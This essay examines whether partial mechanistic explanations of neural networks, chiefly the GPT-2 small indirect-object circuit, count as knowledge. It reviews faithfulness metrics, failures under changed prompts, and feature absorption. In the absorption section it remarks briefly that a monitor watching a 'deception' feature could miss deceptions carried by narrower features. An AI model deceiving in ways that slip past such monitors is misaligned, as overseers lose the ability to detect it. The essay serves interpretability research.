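# Whether Partial Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks Can Count as Knowledge

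## What is a partial mechanistic explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network's internal parts interact to produce its behaviour. Researchers take a network that already does something well, such as finishing a sentence, and try to work out the procedure it uses. Most of their published explanations are partial. Some hold only for certain inputs, some cover only certain parts of the network, and many account for most but not all of an effect or are only roughly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic analysis.

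Accepting a partial explanation may or may not give someone knowledge of the network, depending on what the explanation asserts, whether that is true, and how good the evidence is. This matters in practice. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that testing alone cannot make AI systems safe, because nobody can try every input, so people need to understand how such systems work as a whole. So far, researchers have mostly fragments of that understanding.

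### Inside a network

A neural network is a very large mathematical function that takes in numbers, passes them through a series of layers and outputs other numbers. In a language model, the input numbers stand for pieces of text. What each layer does depends on its weights. Developers design a training process that adjusts these weights little by little until the outputs fit the training data. In almost all cases, they do not understand the mechanisms that result, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between an input and its output, differ from input to input.

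Modern language models are transformers, a type of network that reads text as a row of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each position in the row, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it. The layers contain two main kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head gives each of the other positions a weight and brings over information from those with the most weight. An MLP transforms the information at a single position. At the end, the network turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token.

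Researchers want to know what a network's activations represent. Many single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they take to represent one property of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people in the field use "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the property outside it, so "a curve feature" may mean some activity in a layer or a curve in a photograph. It is clearer to use the word only for the pattern.

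A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers hypothesize carries out one task. They test the hypothesis by changing one of the network's internal values, either deleting it or replacing it with the value from another run, and observing what follows. An explanation built this way is mechanistic in a sense philosophers of science already used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes mechanistic explanation as explaining what a whole does by the organization and activities of its components. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the biologist's routine to networks by decomposing the system, locating the functions in the components, and recomposing it. Kästner and Crook go further and hold that a sufficiently complex network is better studied like an organism than like a machine.

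### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of a partial mechanistic explanation is *Interpretability in the Wild*, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues published in November 2022. It was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all, and was tiny even by the standards of 2022.

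The behaviour is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues generated these sentences by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average gap, called the logit difference, was 3.56. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

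This measure compares two names and ignores every other word. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. So what Wang and colleagues set out to explain is already narrower than "GPT-2 small completes these sentences correctly".

They propose that the network follows an algorithm of three steps:

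1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the heads that do this, they started at the output and worked backwards using a technique called path patching. They ran the network on an ordinary sentence, then on the same sentence with its names replaced by three unrelated ones. Then they took one head's output from the second run and put it into the first, but only along the routes that lead from that head to a chosen destination without passing through another head. If the preference for "Mary" drops, the head contributes to that preference through the chosen destination.

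Patching with the output as the destination identified three especially helpful heads, called name mover heads. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. They also copy names. Given a name, they put it among the network's top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Further patching showed that the name movers attend to Mary rather than John because of four other heads. Removing those four shifts the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". The four heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition of "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

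| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first occurrence |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the repetition by a second route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
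| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Together make up for the name movers when those are knocked out |

The three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect the last two groups. The researchers speculate that the negative heads make the network's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty for mistakes during training. They found the backup heads by accident when they knocked out all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

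### Three tests

Wang and colleagues checked the explanation in the table with three numerical tests, all of which require running the circuit by itself. They do this by knocking out every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with the average over sentences built on the same template with three unrelated names. This average keeps what the sentences have in common (such as that a name belongs here) and removes what varies (which name). They don't set the output to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and *F*(*C*) is that of the circuit.

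A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, that is, if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the effect.

A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect score for faithfulness and never suspect the other. The completeness test is meant to catch this. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, removing *K* from both the circuit and the model should leave only a small gap between them, |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|. There are far too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets and whole groups of heads, and the gaps stayed small. But when they searched for the worst sets, the gap rose as high as 3.09, or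 87% of the original logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence. One of these sets consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could make little sense of such mixtures, so they know that something is missing from the circuit but not what it is.

Minimality tests whether the circuit needs every head it includes. A head passes if it affects the circuit's performance after some set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, but the standard was low. Their contributions ranged from about 1% of the original logit difference, for two of the backup heads, to about 37%, for one of the duplicate token heads.

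Faithfulness by itself settles little, as a comparison in the same paper shows. The paper also tests a naive circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 of the paper's main circuit. Yet random removals revealed that the naive circuit was incomplete, while they had not revealed this for the larger circuit. Under the worst-case search, both did about equally badly.

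### Four ways of being partial

The study is a good specimen because its authors report its gaps so openly, and the gaps are of four different kinds.

An explanation can be partial in the inputs it covers. All the evidence for the circuit comes from sentences on 15 templates, which later researchers varied to see whether the circuit still held. Wang and colleagues tried this first, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening and the final clause so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. This result partly supports the explanation, because a network that relies on detecting repeated names should make more errors when both names repeat. But the algorithm as written would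 remove both names and leave nothing to output, while the model still preferred "Mary" more than three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what the model does in those cases. Whether such sentences count as exceptions depends on the claim's scope, the set of inputs to which it is meant to apply. They are exceptions if the claim covers all sentences with an indirect object, but not if it covers only the 15 templates.

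The 26 heads, each counted at the word position where it matters, make up 1.1% of all the pairs of head and position in the model, but the rest of the model also contributes to the task. The MLPs ran as usual throughout the experiments, inside the "circuit" as well as outside it. Knocking out any one of them after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gave "John" the higher logit. The task therefore needs the MLPs, and the explanation doesn't cover what they contribute.

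An explanation may also account for only part of the size of an effect, here falling short by 13%. The 87% score is an average, so the circuit could recover 87% of the logit difference on every sentence, or all of it on most sentences and none on the rest. The second case would really be a gap over inputs. Barez and colleagues measure the two kinds of gap separately. Coverage is the share of inputs on which intervening on the named parts makes more than a set minimum of difference. Sufficiency is the share of average performance that remains when only the named parts are active, and necessity is the share that disappears when one removes them. The three measures can differ widely. The name movers' necessity is about 5% because the backup heads compensate for their removal, although the name movers do most of the copying in an undisturbed run.

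Finally, every explanation stops at some level of detail. Even a complete account of every weight in GPT-2 small would leave out the transistors. Wang and colleagues say that some heads copy a name and others signal a repetition, but they do not fully work out how the weights inside a head do this, and they list the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads among the things they do not understand. Williams and colleagues describe mechanisms as nested, so a neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event or explain it by ion channels, and both descriptions are equally mechanistic.

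### Leaving out and getting wrong

That last kind of partiality is the most harmless because it only omits detail. Philosophers of science distinguish abstraction, which leaves things out, from idealization, which adds a deliberate falsehood such as a frictionless plane. If a train leaves at 9:14, it is true that it leaves in the morning, even though that statement omits the exact time. Similarly, the truth of "the name movers copy the name they attend to" does not depend on what anyone later says about the matrices that do the copying.

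An explanation that leaves out some inputs, parts or percentage of the behavior can also be true, as long as it doesn't imply that nothing is missing. For example, "On these templates, these 26 heads, with the MLPs running, reproduce 87% of the average logit difference" can be strictly true without filling any of these gaps. An explanation may be false if it uses words like "only", "all" or "whole", or if any reasonable reader would infer them. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by removing duplicated names" contains none of these words, but most people would take it to cover the sentence in which Mary had a good day.

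Coarse labels can also suggest something false. Of the eight backup name mover heads, only four closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Together the eight make up for the loss of the name movers, but they don't each do what a name mover does, as their label might suggest.

A statement that is only approximately right is a different case, because it is not silent about anything. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about its position. By patching in outputs from altered sentences they could reverse either signal, and they summed up the results in a formula:

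logit difference ≈ 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *t*

Here *p* is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed, and *t* is 1 if the name signal is original, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. The formula makes it easy to see that the position signal matters more than the name signal. For an unaltered sentence it gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. Its average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. As an exact equation it is false, and restricting it to certain templates or heads will not make it true.

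### What knowing requires

Even a very useful formula must be strictly true to be known, because knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know what is false. Most philosophers accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), and they treat remarks like "everyone knew the home team would lose", made after the home team has won, as exaggeration. Understanding may be compatible with some falsehood, though philosophers dispute how much. On the traditional analysis, a person must also believe the claim outright, as a settled matter. Someone who gives the indirect-object circuit a 70% chance of being right does not yet believe in it in this sense. Finally, the belief must have proper support. A man who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if it does. Philosophers dispute what counts as proper support.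 Some look to the believer's evidence, others to whether the belief came from a process that mostly yields true beliefs.

These three conditions are not enough. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined thirsty travellers who see what looks like water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot, they happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that there is water there is true and they have reason for it, but they don't know it, because they are right by luck.

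The same thing could easily happen in a laboratory. Suppose a researcher sets a head's output to zero, sees that the model no longer produces the right name, and concludes that the head carries the name. Suppose also that the head does carry it, but that backup heads would have compensated for its loss, and the model failed only because the zero disrupted the later layers. The conclusion is true and rests on a respectable kind of evidence, but the failure the researcher saw had nothing to do with the head carrying the name.

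One proposed remedy is to require that the belief not be inferred from any falsehood. This would rule out the researcher's belief, which relied on the false assumption that the deletion removed the head's information and did nothing else. But it would not rule out every belief that is true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in a park who sees a robot dog that looks exactly like a real one and believes that there is a dog in the field. There is a real dog in the field, but it is just out of his sight. His belief is true by luck, yet he seems to form it by looking, without inferring it from anything. Philosophers largely agree that beliefs true by luck in this way are not knowledge, but they have not agreed on a condition that excludes all of them.

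Biology, psychology and economics raise the same question about partial explanations, because scientists in these fields explain and predict with generalizations that have exceptions. For example, a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but not in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), the success of biology, more than anything else, convinced philosophers that some genuine scientific knowledge does not fit the model of physics, and they then had to work out what a claim with exceptions asserts.

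## How and where do published explanations fail?

Researchers have documented many exceptions to explanations of neural networks. Some appear when the prompts change. Others appear only when someone tests the explanation differently or looks at single prompts instead of averages. Much of the evidence concerns the indirect-object circuit and GPT-2 small, because researchers have tested that circuit more often than any other explanation of a language model.

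### Changing the prompts

The three-step algorithm for indirect objects has no name left to output when both names occur twice, yet GPT-2 small still usually chooses the right one. In 2022 Wang and colleagues tested such prompts on the whole model but not on the circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used 200 ordinary prompts, 200 in which an inserted sentence such as "Mary was happy" repeats the indirect object, and 200 in which "Mary" occurs three times.

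| Occurrences of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit kept working where the algorithm fails, and it outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. That is also a failure, because a faithful circuit's confidence in "Mary" would have fallen with the model's.

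The test itself was the cause. It uses averages to replace the rest of the network, along with almost every route into the heads that detect repetition. The only remaining route starts at the second "John". In the whole model these heads also receive the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit the only repeated name they can detect is always the wrong answer, which biases the circuit towards the right one. For example, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the whole model, but attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit.

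Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit from scratch on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads and had to add only 10 connections to the original 110 when "Mary" occurred twice, and 20 when it occurred three times. The enlarged circuits reproduced between 76% and 80% of the model's logit difference. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. It does better when the indirect object comes first in the sentence, and one of the previous token heads attends mostly to whichever name came first.

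The list of parts and most of the roles assigned to them held up well on the new prompts, but the algorithm did not. It is still fair to say that these heads turn attention away from repeated names, but the claim that the model removes repeated names and outputs the one that remains is false outside the original templates.

These results come from one model and one kind of alteration. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity (three people instead of two, for instance) or the subject matter while keeping the task the same. For each variant, an automatic method picked out the 5% of connections that mattered most, and the researchers tested the resulting circuit on the other variants. They counted a failure only when the loss of faithfulness was larger than chance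 variation would produce. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For the indirect-object task the counts were 3, 14 and 4, and none of the three pairs where both circuits worked was in GPT-2 small.

How well circuits transferred varied greatly between tasks. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in all nine pairs. But in one of the larger models, a circuit for recalling which object is in which box scored 0.93 on prompts about the first object in the list and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, and a researcher who saw only the first score would have had no warning of the second.

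A circuit can score well even when there is no single mechanism to explain. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box prompts in equal parts and used the same method to find one circuit for both. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits found for each task separately. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks evidently rely on different mechanisms. The mixed circuit was close to a union of the two separate circuits, with only 2% of its connections in neither. Other tasks that nobody mixed on purpose could also involve two mechanisms without anyone noticing. Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts by which connections matter for each before looking for circuits. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees that the parts it certifies stay the same when a few of the examples used to find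 them are swapped.

### Changing the measurement

Even with the prompts fixed, the faithfulness score depends on how researchers delete the rest of the network. They can replace a head's output with zero, an average or its value on another prompt. They can do this to whole heads or single connections, at every word or only at the words the circuit does not include. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

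Varying these choices on the indirect-object circuit turned the original 87% into scores above 100% in some versions and below 0% in others. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, because it kept exactly the connections and word positions that Wang and colleagues had named, typically scored well above 100%. The order of the arithmetic also mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

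Newer measurements of the same 26 heads also vary. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used a scale on which an empty circuit, which keeps none of the heads, scores zero. They obtained 96% when they replaced the other heads with averages, 64% with values from another prompt, and 91% with constants fitted to keep the output as close to the model's as possible.

Part of this variation is harmless, because different deletions test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny networks compiled from known programs, whose mechanisms are therefore known. One of these networks computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes this information and ruins the output, so the connection counts as part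 of the circuit, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't count. An earlier study had judged three automatic methods to be imperfect on such networks, but its answer key was based on setting connections to zero, while the methods swapped in values from other inputs. Once Miller and colleagues matched the key to the methods, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

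The same holds for "Mary" and "John". Deletion by zero tests how the model decides that a name should come next as well as which name it chooses, while deletion by averages tests only the choice of name. A score of 87% therefore applies to one particular contrast, and an explanation that omits the contrast is incomplete but easy to fix. But Miller and colleagues add that several of the choices about how to measure the score often have no clearly correct option, and in those cases the score partly reflects the habits of whoever measured it.

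Some evaluation practices make a circuit look better than it is. Automatic methods usually select individual connections, but many evaluations then keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping the extra connections raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the worst case, nearly all of the apparent success came from connections that the explanation does not include.

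*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness scores are sometimes unreliable even for ranking circuits. It ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of a set of test tasks with known reference circuits, and compared circuits of equal size. In some pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing behaviour on new prompts. Among such pairs from one method, with deleted activations replaced by zero, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Changing the replacement values also changed which circuit looked better.

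### Looking behind the average

The circuit's score averages 87% but varies widely between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably matter little, since any percentage becomes enormous when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The spread in the middle matters more because it means the circuit matches the model on average but not on many ordinary sentences.

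Also in 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which circuits match their models worst. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 sources of replacement values and compared the circuit's probabilities for the next word with the model's. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and would be about 5 if the model were certain of a word to which the circuit gave one chance in 150. For the indirect-object circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. A circuit for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", where the model must continue with a larger number, did better, averaging 2.09 with a maximum of 5.31. Even in the ten worst cases for this circuit, the circuit's most probable answer was the same as the model's.

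This was a harsher test than the original one, because the replacement values came from sentences with a different place and object as well as different names. Some of the failures were due to those values. For a third circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions, seven of the ten worst cases shared the same replacement. Many of the worst indirect-object cases involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso guessed that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts.

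A single prompt can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a very small circuit may agree with the model on one prompt by coincidence, just as two different curves can cross at a point. Adding more of the right connections can then worsen the score on that prompt while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall. So a perfect match on one input is weak evidence for a circuit and a mismatch is not decisive against it, while a pattern over many inputs is stronger evidence.

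Zhang and colleagues found such a pattern in the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. With averages as replacements, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts it got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the right one in the other 85% of the model's errors. Three circuits found by automatic methods had the same weakness to varying degrees, and the best of them reproduced 41.7% of the errors. These mismatches barely affect an average over all prompts, because the model's errors make up less than 1% of them.

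The gap might arise because the model makes errors by narrow margins, so that any small disturbance would change its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had reached by equally narrow margins. The gap often shrank on multiple-choice science questions but remained on indirect objects in every version they tried.

A search for the circuit's missing parts started with the 26 heads and added 63 combinations of a head and a word position. On 26,000 fresh prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar kind typically reached 29%, so the circuit's larger size does not fully explain the gain. The enlarged circuit matched 137 more errors, but it no longer matched 106 correct answers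 that the original had matched.

The additions also helped explain many of the errors. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 newly reproduced errors and replaced what the added heads had read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack". In 107 cases the circuit switched to the right name. When they held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects which name the circuit predicts, partly through heads in the original circuit, although the three-step algorithm gives the object no role. This makes the guess about kisses and necklaces more plausible, though nobody has shown that the same heads are responsible for both.

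### A feature that goes silent

Researchers had to discover case by case how the object word influences the answer. Other exceptions follow from the method that produced the explanation, so researchers can work them out in advance. The best-studied example concerns features.

To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalizes the autoencoder for using many patterns at once. Researchers then look at the words on which a pattern is active and give it a label, such as "starts with S". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that a feature with a convincing label can stay silent on words that plainly fit it. They call this feature absorption, and it comes about as follows:

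1. The autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short".
2. Whenever "short" occurs, both labels apply, so the natural description needs both features.
3. Two active features cost more than one. If the "short" feature also contains some of the "starts with S" pattern, it can do the work of both, and the sum remains just as accurate.
4. Training therefore favours an autoencoder whose "starts with S" feature is active on other S-words but silent on "short".

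Chanin and colleagues found this case in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The feature for S was a good detector overall, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms or misses, but it was inactive on "short". The "short" feature matched the "starts with S" pattern only about a fifth as closely as the S feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied roughly the usual amount of that pattern. Deleting the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than deleting any other feature did. The deletion had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" part.

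They also produced absorption in an artificial setting. The autoencoder recovered all four of the setting's independent features, but when they made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared, and they proved that it lowers the quantity that training minimizes. Absorption also appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, several hundred in all, and was more common in those with larger dictionaries or those trained to keep fewer features active. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main feature is inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder that learns hierarchies of features, still uses the first-letter test to measure absorption.

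The network can still spell "short", but the claim that this feature marks words beginning with S has an exception. People usually check such a claim by looking at words on which the feature is active, so they miss the exceptions, where absorption leaves it inactive. Chanin and colleagues worry about uses in which a miss would have serious consequences. Someone monitoring a feature labelled "deception" might see no activity during the kinds of deception that have a narrower feature of their own.

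### From one task to ordinary text

All the circuits so far explain a chosen task, which is a tiny part of what a model does. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues instead picked a single attention head in GPT-2 small and tried to explain what it does across the whole range of web text.

The head was one of the two negative name mover heads, which make the right name less likely in the indirect-object task. This behaviour makes more sense on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more probable. The head does the same to "Mary" when the name movers predict it, although in that case the repetition is correct. Knocking out the name movers therefore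 leaves the negative heads with little to suppress, which explains some of the compensation that Wang and colleagues observed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the negative heads.

To measure how much of the head's work this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the damage with that of replacing its whole direct output with an average. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They described it as the most comprehensive account of a language-model component to date, and they were unusually frank about how far the figure depends on the measure:

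| What they measured | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in the predicted probabilities | 76.9% |
| Net change in prediction error | 82% |
| Size of the change in prediction error, whether better or worse | 45% |
| Probabilities, with attention computed only from the word about to be copied | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and adjustments fitted for each word | 61% |

The second and third figures differ because gains and losses cancel in a net total, and the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. The last two come from a stricter test of what determines where the head attends, the least understood part of the explanation. The 76.9% figure also calls for caution. McDougall and colleagues applied the same procedure to other heads in the late layers, and for many of them it preserved more than half of the effect, although nobody thinks their function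 is copy suppression. The head they had chosen scored highest, so the explanation does capture something particular to it, but a good part of the score doesn't depend on copy suppression.

Researchers soon disagreed about whether such numbers are high enough. In an online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one side offered the copy-suppression head as the best example of explaining a component on all of a model's data. The other side wanted something like 99%. It argued that, by the same kind of measure, GPT-2 small already achieves most of the performance of GPT-4, a far more capable model. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what much weaker models can do and miss everything that makes GPT-4 a concern. The reply was that an incomplete explanation can still be useful, and that some of the shortfall may come from interventions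 that disrupt the network rather than from an undiscovered mechanism. The copy-suppression figures don't settle the dispute because they measure how much is unexplained, not what the unexplained part contains.

Anthropic's attribution graphs widened the range of behaviour under study, though each graph covers only one prompt. Researchers replace part of the model with a more readable substitute made of features, then trace which features contributed to which in producing the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, to study behaviours including how it plans rhymes and adds numbers. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so this figure is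 not directly comparable with the 76.9% for the copy-suppression head. Their published case studies come from that quarter, and they say that even these graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism.

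## What does an explanation assert if it holds only on some inputs?

Researchers seldom make clear whether an exception would refute their explanation. For example, "This head copies the name that has not been repeated" is a fair summary of what a name mover head does in the indirect-object task. Because the sentence has no "all", "most" or "usually", it could mean that the head always does this, that it does so nine times out of ten, or that it would do so if other heads did not interfere.

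*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, so the evidence rarely forces a choice between readings of what they assert. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that "mechanism" and "circuit" can stand for different quantities in different papers, so a result may address a different question from the one the claim raises. *Position* (2026) calls for researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims and faults Wang and colleagues for not doing so, although they did publish their templates.

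In an invented example, a researcher runs a model on 1,000 prompts, each with one repeated name and one unrepeated name, and records whether the head raises the logit of the unrepeated name more than that of the repeated one. The head does this on 900 prompts. It fails on all 80 prompts that contain quoted speech and on 20 others that show no pattern. Its success rate on prompts without quoted speech is therefore 900 out of 920, or 97.8%.

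In the table, *x* stands for any prompt with exactly one unrepeated name, and *C*(*x*) means that the head copies that name on *x*.

| Reading | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict universal | For every *x*, *C*(*x*) | One failure on any prompt |
| Universal over a stated scope *S* | For every *x* in *S*, *C*(*x*) | One failure inside *S* |
| Frequency | On distribution *D*, the probability of *C*(*x*) is *r* | A large sample from *D* with a clearly different rate |
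| Comparative | With the rest held fixed, more attention to a name gives that name a higher logit | Two runs that differ only in attention, where more attention does not raise the logit |
| Generic | Gen *x*: *C*(*x*), where "Gen" marks a general claim without a number | Disputed, but never a single failure |
| Normality | If *x* is normal, *C*(*x*) | Failure on most prompts, or on prompts where nothing is out of the ordinary, depending on the account |
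| Capacity | The head is disposed to do *C*, even where other parts prevent it | Failure that persists when the other influences are removed |

### Always

In *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, Keil defines an exception as a case that meets a law's condition but lacks the result the law predicts. On the strict reading, one such case makes the sentence about the head false. This reading comes from the classical empiricist view that laws describe regularities without exceptions. Keil cites the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a law is at least an exceptionless regularity, as a defender of this view.

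A true claim of this kind would be very useful, because anyone could rely on it for any prompt. But asserting one is risky. The philosopher Peter Geach, whom Keil also quotes, thought it rash to assert a uniformity as a fact, since that means betting that nothing has ever interfered with it or ever will. For a language model, the claim would have to hold even for prompts that nobody has thought of, including nonsense and text written to confuse the model. In the invented example, it has already failed a hundred times.

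Stating the scope reduces the risk. "On prompts without quoted speech, the head copies the unrepeated name" is still a universal claim, but about fewer prompts. This reading fits the view of Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), who deny that genuinely hedged laws exist. They call a hedge "lazy" if someone could spell out all the conditions and leaves them out only for convenience. Spelling them out gives an ordinary strict law with more conditions, which needs no special theory.

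The scoped claim is still false in the example, because 20 prompts without quoted speech are also failures. The researcher could narrow the scope to the 900 successes, but the claim would then only describe those results and not predict new ones. The same problem arises with GPT-2 small, which occasionally prefers the wrong name even on the original indirect-object templates. The claim "on these templates the model prefers the indirect object" is therefore false if it means every sentence. A scope that someone can describe in advance will usually contain a few failures, and a single failure makes a universal claim false.

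### How often

A claim about frequency can be true despite exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have recently explored the idea that laws with exceptions are statistical claims, and one of them, John Roberts, takes them to be vague statements about frequencies whose content depends on the context. The sentence about the head would then mean that the head copies the unrepeated name at some high rate, which is true. If the researcher drew the 1,000 prompts at random from a larger collection, the rate in that collection is probably within two percentage points of 90%.

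It is true only of that collection, however. If a share *q* of the prompts contains quoted speech, and the head does as well as before on each type, then

success rate = (1 − *q*) × 900/920

In the original set, *q* is 0.08, which gives a rate of 90%. If quoted speech makes up half the prompts, *q* is 0.5 and the rate falls to about 49%, even though the network hasn't changed. Someone who read "the head copies the unrepeated name 90% of the time" and then ran the model on interviews would find the head wrong more often than right, although the published figure was correct.

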